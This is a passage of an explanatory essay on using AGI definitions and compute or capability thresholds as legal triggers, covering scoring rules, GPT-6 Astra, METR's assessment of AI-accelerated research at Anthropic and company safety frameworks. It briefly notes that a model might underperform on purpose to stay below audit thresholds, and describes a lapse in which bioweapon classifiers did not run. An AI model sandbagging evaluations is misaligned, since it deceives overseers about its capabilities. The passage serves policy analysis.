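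The stricter rules also have problems. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's score of 16 depends on the size of that number. With a floor of one per cent, the score would be about 39. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results over a range of rules from the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. This is a sensible compromise for tracking progress, but a company whose legal duties depended on the score would want to know why Fourati chose that range.

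### Governance tiers built on the score

Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition in October 2025. The same month, *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposed attaching duties to a modified version of it. Reynolds weights each ability by how closely it is tied to general intelligence in people, giving reasoning 14 per cent and speed 6 per cent. A system must also pass three tests of stability. Evaluators check whether its pattern of strengths holds when test conditions change, whether it remembers what they taught it up to a week later, and whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts. The geometric mean of the three results is a stability score between 0 and 1.

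| Tier | Weighted score above | Stability above | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.75 | Quarterly assessments and transparency reports |
| B | 75% | 0.85, and at least 70% or so of taught material retained after 72 hours | Independent audits, outside attempts to break the system, published results |
| C | 90% | 0.9, with each stability test above a level based on human performance | Deployment restrictions, alignment tests, a study of social effects |

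Reynolds calls the numbers illustrative and wants regulators to set the real ones after testing many models. The choice of weights alone can determine whether a system passes. In the example of nine perfect scores and one score of 10, the weighted total is about 87 if the weak ability is reasoning and about 95 if it is speed, so the system would fail a threshold of 90 in the first case and pass it in the second. The illustrative weights raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64, based on its published scores, which is enough to pass the first part of tier A. They also reduce the weight of long-term memory storage from 10 per cent to 7, although Reynolds's main complaint about the original score is that it penalises missing memory too little.

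The stability tests are supposed to make up for that, but they make the tiers a poor safety rule, because a system that doesn't retain what it was taught can still do a lot of damage within hours. Even with perfect results on the other two tests, a system would have to retain about 42 per cent of what it was taught to reach tier A. A system that retained less would be exempt from even quarterly assessments, however good it was at everything else. This follows from the aim of identifying general intelligence.

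Reynolds also designed the tests to catch developers who inflate their scores. For example, a lottery decides the test conditions. Developers have a reason to inflate scores when a high score is good publicity. But if 75 points triggered compulsory audits, a developer might prefer to score 74, and a lottery does little to detect a model that underperforms on purpose.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

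In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition of AGI or a test for it.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks. These results are impressive, but they don't establish that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, as the charter's definition requires. *Levels of AGI* would require a comparison with skilled adults across most tasks, which Google DeepMind says the field lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not Astra. Astra's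 total would depend heavily on long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero, and on whether graders gave credit for software that stores information for the model.

The same issue explains the large gap between Astra's two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, would count a system as AGI if it could learn everything people can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, from two versions of the software that connects the model to the games.

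Under the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories so that it can reuse earlier work. The headline scores also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does. At the maximum setting, Astra scores 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up and 98.6 per cent under the other. At the low setting, it scores 17.5 and 98.0 per cent, so extra reasoning matters far more when Astra has to rely on its own notes.

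OpenAI had found the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

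Both set-ups are defensible. The standard one compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The other is closer to what customers use. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, though most people would learn to take better notes. A law that set a threshold at 90 per cent would have to specify the software, because Astra scores above it with one set-up and far below it with the other. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says only that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9 per cent.

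ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, even at the higher score. With OpenAI's set-up and the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, which ARC Prize counts as surpassing human efficiency. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations in life don't have.

A claim of AGI also has to be about a particular system. Within days of the executives' remarks, OpenAI announced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The result shows what OpenAI's models can do together, but a regulator assessing Astra could not credit it with finding the proof.

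Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found similarly mixed results for an earlier generation of models. The paper takes the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks, and checks it against five kinds of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim met one kind and failed three, and it could not be judged against the economic kind without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and Astra has since weakened one of the negative verdicts, which relied on a 24 per cent score on an earlier ARC test. But the paper's explanation for the disagreement still holds. The definitions measure different things, so better evidence about a system need not make their results agree. Whoever chooses the definition therefore has considerable influence over when a law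 takes effect, and Aguilera Briones wants public bodies to check who wrote a definition, who profits from it and who may revise it.

### How definitions change policy advice

RAND ran a series of wargames in 2024 in which participants advised on how to respond to AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the recommendations "varied dramatically" with how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Because both varied, the exercises can't show the effect of the definition alone. But a participant who thinks of AGI as a better office assistant will presumably want different policies from one who expects machines that pursue their own goals.

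In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both dates now look very late, and part of the gap reflects the time it takes to put a technology to use. Still, if two laws were triggered by human-level AI but each used a different one of these definitions, they could take effect 69 years apart.

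Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk, even when they look at the same data and use the same definition.

### Irving's reply

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, responds to complaints that AGI is too vague by arguing that a real destination can have a vague boundary. Nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin, but a driver who keeps heading south from Munich will reach them. Disagreement about whether Astra is AGI may only mean that it is near the boundary.

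Irving's reply answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and they doubt that something so hard to recognise can be a milestone. But the Industrial Revolution had no clear starting date either, and it mattered a great deal. The reply doesn't weaken their argument that new technology takes decades to spread through an economy, because that argument doesn't depend on AGI being vague.

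A legal rule needs a trigger that can be measured as well as one that is real. Legislators can often draw an exact line through a vague concept. People mature gradually, but a voting age of 18 works because age has a single scale and everyone agrees who is older. AGI has no agreed scale. By the arithmetic mean, a system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 10 on a tenth is closer to AGI than a system that scores 85 on all ten, but by the geometric mean it is further away. Moving the threshold doesn't resolve that disagreement. Legislators would first have to decide which weaknesses matter for the rule's purpose, since a system's hearing, for example, is irrelevant to a rule against cyberattacks.

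Irving's reply supports laws that don't depend on whether a particular system is AGI. A government can fund research on controlling AGI, or order its agencies to plan for it, without deciding whether Astra qualifies. It could also require developers to report test results well before their systems reach the range where AGI status is disputed, though this would mean some paperwork for systems that turn out to be harmless. But imposing a prison sentence or ending a revenue share requires deciding whether a specific system was AGI on a specific date.

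## Whether risk changes when AI becomes general

Suppose everyone agreed that a score of 100 on a certain test meant AGI, and a system that scored 99 last month scored 100 today. A law that gave its developer new duties from today would make sense if the last point brought a new danger, or at least coincided with one. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would do neither. In their AI Snake Oil essay, they argue that AGI is not a milestone, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and policymakers no reason to act differently.

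### Slow adoption and uneven abilities

Their main argument is that technology spreads slowly. An invention changes an economy only when people put it to use, which requires products, trained staff, reorganised firms and new laws. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3 per cent, and it was remarkable because it lasted so long. If AI spreads at a similar pace, the economy will change little on the day a system becomes general, and workers will have time to move to tasks that AI doesn't yet do.

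Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to have a sudden effect like that of the atomic bomb, which contributed to a quick end to the Second World War and then reshaped international politics. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and with so many people involved, secrets don't last long. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They think which country makes better use of AI matters more than which one builds AGI first.

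This is a good argument against using AGI as a trigger for economic policy. It is less convincing about attacks and accidents, since a criminal with a capable hacking agent doesn't have to wait for firms to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can limit the power they give a system however capable it becomes, but that claim needs its own defence.

Another argument is that AI's abilities develop unevenly. A model that can help somebody design a virus is dangerous even if it lacks unrelated skills, such as following a musical beat. A duty that begins at AGI would come too late for any dangerous skill that develops before the others. But this only shows that an AGI threshold isn't enough by itself. A government could regulate the early skills one at a time and still add further duties once a system became general.

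### Many agents, none of them general

Most definitions of AGI assume it will be a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general ability may first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills and pass work to one another. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI".

An AGI threshold applied to individual agents could miss a group that is general as a whole. Under the 100-point definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, ten agents could each have full marks for a different one of the ten abilities and none for the other nine, so each would score 10. If a program sent every question to the right agent, the group would score 100. Real groups would do worse, because most work needs several abilities at once and agents lose information when they hand over a task, but a group could still be far more general than its best member.

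If one company runs all the agents, a regulator can treat them as one system and test them together. This is much harder when the agents belong to different companies and buy services from each other, because nobody built the whole group or has the authority to submit it for testing. Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled markets for such agents, with audit records, reputations and human oversight. Regulators would need a trigger other than AGI for those controls, since none of the agents may ever qualify as AGI.

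### Harms that already exist

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that AGI is a vague term that helps executives avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money. For example, they cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that people shouldn't worry about AI's climate emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also think promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

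Critics who say an AGI threshold distracts from existing harms argue partly that AGI isn't close, because chatbots are good at only one thing, predicting words. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are enough to make that claim look weak. Their other arguments don't depend on it. Legislators have limited time, and if the rules start at AGI, a company can answer a complaint about discrimination or fraud by saying its product falls below the threshold. But fear of superintelligence can also produce rules for present systems. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a federal department with authority over models well short of AGI. Whether an AGI threshold distracts from existing harms probably depends on what else is in the law.

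### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

The most developed case for treating AGI as a real change in risk comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (a wide scope, including tasks the system wasn't trained for) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Developers achieved each property separately some time ago. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert only at that. GPT-4 was general, but by Aguirre's standards it was neither expert nor autonomous.

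Aguirre argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. This combination makes people effective, so a system that had it could replace them outright and would be very hard to control. His argument is more plausible than the idea that generality is dangerous in itself. If a highly capable system acts alone in just one field, its designers have some chance of listing the ways it can go wrong. If it is also general, it can respond to an obstacle with methods from any other field.

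Aguirre would hold developers of such systems strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness. US law already does this for people who transport explosives. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Regulation would follow the same pattern. In the table, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

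| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and a killswitch that nobody can remove |
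| RT-4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A system can qualify for RT-3 without being "full" AGI, a term Aguirre reserves for systems that match the best experts at essentially everything. It counts as strongly autonomous if somebody could easily make it carry out long tasks without much oversight, and as strongly intelligent if it matches human experts across a broad range of tasks. In early 2025 Aguirre already rated OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence. The leading agents of late 2026 plausibly qualify on all three counts, so governments that adopted these tiers might have to start with RT-3.

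Counting properties also classifies some systems oddly. An expert virology model that only answered questions would be strong in one property, so it would belong in RT-1 with a self-driving car. Aguirre accepts that such a model should probably go in a higher tier, which means keeping a list of dangerous fields.

The ban in RT-4 depends on computation, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a model is AGI. Aguirre (2025) explains in *How to not build AGI* that a prohibition needs the crispest possible definitions, while powerful general AI involves many grey areas that institutions will have to manage. So even a writer who thinks AGI could end human control would not make the ban depend on recognising AGI.

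### Harms nobody listed

A list of dangerous abilities, like the three that the main AI companies track, covers only what its authors thought of. Aguirre imagines a crime syndicate that uses AGI to hack, impersonate, spy on and blackmail thousands of people at once, while it keeps up with the police and designs new schemes. Of these abilities, the companies track only hacking. A threshold for general ability would bring the system under scrutiny even if nobody had predicted the crime.

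This seems to be the best reason to give generality some role in a rule. It supports broad testing and reporting for any system competent at many things, but not a threshold specifically at human level, since a system somewhat short of that could also blackmail people.

A single line at AGI might also be easier to agree on. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies who can hardly communicate may still keep to a limit such as "no gas", whereas "some gas" leads to arguments about how much. "Don't build machines that can replace us" is similarly simple, and would probably attract more public support than a cap of 10^27 operations. But "no gas" works because soldiers can tell when somebody has used gas. Two governments could both promise not to build AGI and then disagree for years about whether one of them had. A treaty could state the phrase as its purpose and set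 limits that inspectors can measure.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Of the arguments for a turning point, recent evidence has most strengthened the one about a feedback loop. If AI can do AI research, better models speed up the research, which produces still better models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this can go on without limit, because progress also depends on computing power, data that people have to collect in the real world, and researchers willing to leave popular ideas behind. But they concede they could be wrong, and they want early warning systems for such a loop. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, since either AGI or a feedback loop could exist without the other.

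In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine whether its AI development was accelerating. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies do give it access to their models. Over about 11 weeks, a small team studied performance data for released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

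The figure of two is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and warned that it might not extend to other work. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

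Outsiders can't check the most important part because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information. METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. The missing material includes the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration.

A doubling is also a bigger change than it sounds, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve because developers use more computation and find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four while computation still contributes one, methods have to contribute three, which is three times their old rate. If methods normally contributed twice as much as computation, the factor would be 2.5.

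Finding better methods takes labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computers, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten. On this estimate, it is as if every researcher at Anthropic did ten days' work each day.

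Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the square root. It is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally, but people can easily misjudge their own productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the code is as good as it used to be, coding agents alone must still have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

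None of this settles whether the acceleration will sustain itself, since a company might speed up once and then stay at that pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be read as a single jump, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough for a company to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers. They say METR's estimate was the biggest single reason they changed their minds, so their forecast isn't independent support for it. The data cover only one year at one company, which is enough to take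 a self-reinforcing loop seriously but not to show how far it will go.

### Freelance work and the wider economy

Outside the AI companies, the evidence is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

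The same month, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the stock market boom that came with it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption roughly predicts a 16-fold rise in the score alongside such modest gains. But this doesn't show that adoption will take decades, because most of the rise happened within the past year and the figures would look much the same if firms needed only five years to adopt AI. The index counts against their claim that making AI useful would require separate work in each field, since Fable 5.2, a general model, did acceptable work on two-fifths of the projects.

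AI companies are the main exception to slow adoption. Anthropic can use a new model in its own research before any customer sees it. A feedback loop would therefore start in the industry that adopts AI fastest, and slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not prevent it. Faster research also makes a lead matter more. If research moves at twice the old speed, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace, so Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about small leads looks weaker than it did in 2025.

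The evidence strengthens the argument from uneven abilities. Anthropic's research sped up while the best public models still failed most of the freelance projects, although Anthropic's unreleased models may have done better. The evidence also gives some support to the argument about cooperating agents, because the speed-up came from people, models and computers working together, and a test of any one model would have missed it. But it is not evidence about agents that trade across company boundaries.

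The results partly support Aguirre's account. Anthropic describes engineers who direct and review the code that AI writes, so the acceleration began while people were still closely involved. If the acceleration leads to danger, that danger will have started to build before AI combined high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre partly anticipated this, because *Keep the Future Human* treats AI that matches human researchers at AI research as a critical threshold in its own right.

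### Research automation as a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, already has a threshold of this kind. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic crosses the threshold when two conditions hold. First, overall capabilities are advancing, or are about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the cause is plausibly AI's own work on research rather than more computation or other inputs.

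Anthropic's use of this threshold shows how hard it is to apply. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that it already had.

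Much of this disagreement comes from applying an exact threshold to a very inexact estimate. With a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.9, nobody can say with confidence whether the company is above or below two. The baseline is also a problem, because a company that made rapid progress before AI could help needs a higher rate to double it, and a new company has no earlier rate to compare with. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could also attribute its progress to new hires or more chips.

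Research automation is still a better trigger than AGI for most safety duties. The speed of research can be measured on a single scale, so nobody has to decide how to weight abilities as different as hearing and mathematics. This trigger is tied to a specific way people could lose control of AI, and it can give warning before anyone has built a system that outperforms people at everything. It also covers models that companies use only internally, which a rule based on product launches would miss. It does not help against biological attacks or mass unemployment, so governments would need other thresholds for those.

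The duties should demand no more precision than the measurements can provide. A ban on AI that can "greatly" accelerate research, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, would require more precision than METR could achieve even with unusual access. Reporting and outside inspection require much less, and could begin at an estimated speed-up of perhaps 1.5, when a mistake would only mean some paperwork for a company. Inspectors could also look at simpler quantities, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without help, which Lifland and colleagues say Anthropic has already charted over time. Inspectors would need to see figures that the public can't, which Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena.

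## Thresholds set by training compute and dangerous capabilities

The main argument for compute thresholds is that training compute is easy to estimate. A developer can do it with simple arithmetic before a training run starts, whereas METR needed about 11 weeks and a great deal of confidential data to estimate how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, but it is a quick way to pick out the models that deserve proper testing.

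### Counting operations

For most language models, the estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six per parameter per token.

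Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, roughly the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta published in 2024:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but about a third of the 10^26 used in US rules. A model with the same number of parameters would have stayed below the EU threshold if the developer had stopped training at about 4.1 trillion tokens, and would have needed about 42 trillion to reach the US threshold.

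Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for these N should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. It still competed with models trained with far more compute.

### Which compute rules are in force

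The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, the developer of a new model in this category has had to test it (including by attacking it), reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. At the same time, the developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the Commission decides. Poor results on broad benchmarks would be an obvious argument, while good safeguards would probably be a weaker one, since the presumption is about what the model can do.

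In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but state laws use the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. California has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal procedure. New York's RAISE Act, which also uses the 10^26 threshold, is due to take effect in January 2027.

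DeepSeek-V3 shows that an efficient developer can build a strong model below the threshold, which is the main weakness of these rules. Training compute also leaves out whatever a model gains later from tools and extra running time. To address this, the EU lets the Commission designate smaller models on other grounds. A fixed threshold also catches more models every year as computing gets cheaper, but the Commission can raise it.

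Both answers are adequate if the threshold only decides which models get a closer look, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. They would not be adequate for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would halt development at the same 10^25 operations that trigger testing in Europe.

### From a route to harm to a safeguard

Capability thresholds began mostly as company policy. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. Koessler and colleagues think capability is currently the best trigger for such precautions.

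The developer first describes a route to harm. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) considers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. This takes a lot of knowledge and skill, and many of the steps tend to fail.

Anthropic uses the name CB-1 for the level at which a model could get such people past these obstacles. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" them obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

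Then the developer tests for that ability. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists and two chemical weapons specialists had questioned the model as an attacker might. Other people had used it to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus that was already in the scientific literature. Anthropic also ran automated tests on several versions of the model, including one without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and reported the best score from any version.

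Someone then has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but applied the safeguards anyway.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous content. Anthropic also vets users who need an exemption and guards the model's parameters against theft.

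A company can do all of this correctly and still leave a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, a failure that no test of the model's abilities would have revealed. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

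### Cyberattack thresholds and Astra

OpenAI defines two capability levels for each dangerous domain. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

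OpenAI applied these rules to Astra in August 2026, four weeks before its release. After a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). "Cannot rule out" is a useful standard for a safety rule because a company doesn't need to prove that a model is dangerous before acting.

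But developers also need to plan what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from 2025, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do if a model reached the Critical threshold. A company without such a plan would have to design its safeguards after it had the model.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels". To gain time, the company's testers also use a lower alert threshold that prompts closer study. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

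Anthropic also tests its models' hacking skills, but its policy has no threshold for them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds this odd, though he grants there is an argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to warrant one.

### Three definitions of automated research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that does AI research, but they put it in very different places.

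| Company | What crosses the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
| Google DeepMind (automation level) | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
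| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI's own work | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and outside review |

A model could easily cross OpenAI's threshold for automated research while falling far short of Google DeepMind's. If a company announces that its model is below the threshold, the public learns little without knowing which definition the company used.

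Anthropic has had particular trouble with its own threshold. In February 2026 the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities.

The difference is large because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which requires an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

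In July Anthropic revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI speeds up research but other sources of progress decline, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It excluded them because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. Anthropic admits in its notes on the change that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

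Including forecasts is sensible, since benchmark results come out only after the research that produced them, but it makes the decision harder to check. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and the filing doesn't identify those models or give their expected dates. The consequences are also unclear, and Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says its assessment that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it is uncertain, and the filing dropped an earlier statement that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

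### Risk tiers in the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, connects the two kinds of threshold. The 10^25 presumption largely determines which developers have the extra duties, and the code gives those developers a voluntary way to show that they are meeting those duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

Signatories have to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, and may also use other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. In cybersecurity, for example, a company might have one tier for models that help a novice exploit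 known flaws and a higher one for models that can break into a defended network unaided.

The signatory then explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in testing. It has to reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier it has reached so far, so the regulator gets some notice.

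Under the code, each company defines its own tiers, subject to review by the Commission's AI Office, so one company could be much more cautious than another and both would comply.

### How Anthropic rewrote its weapons threshold

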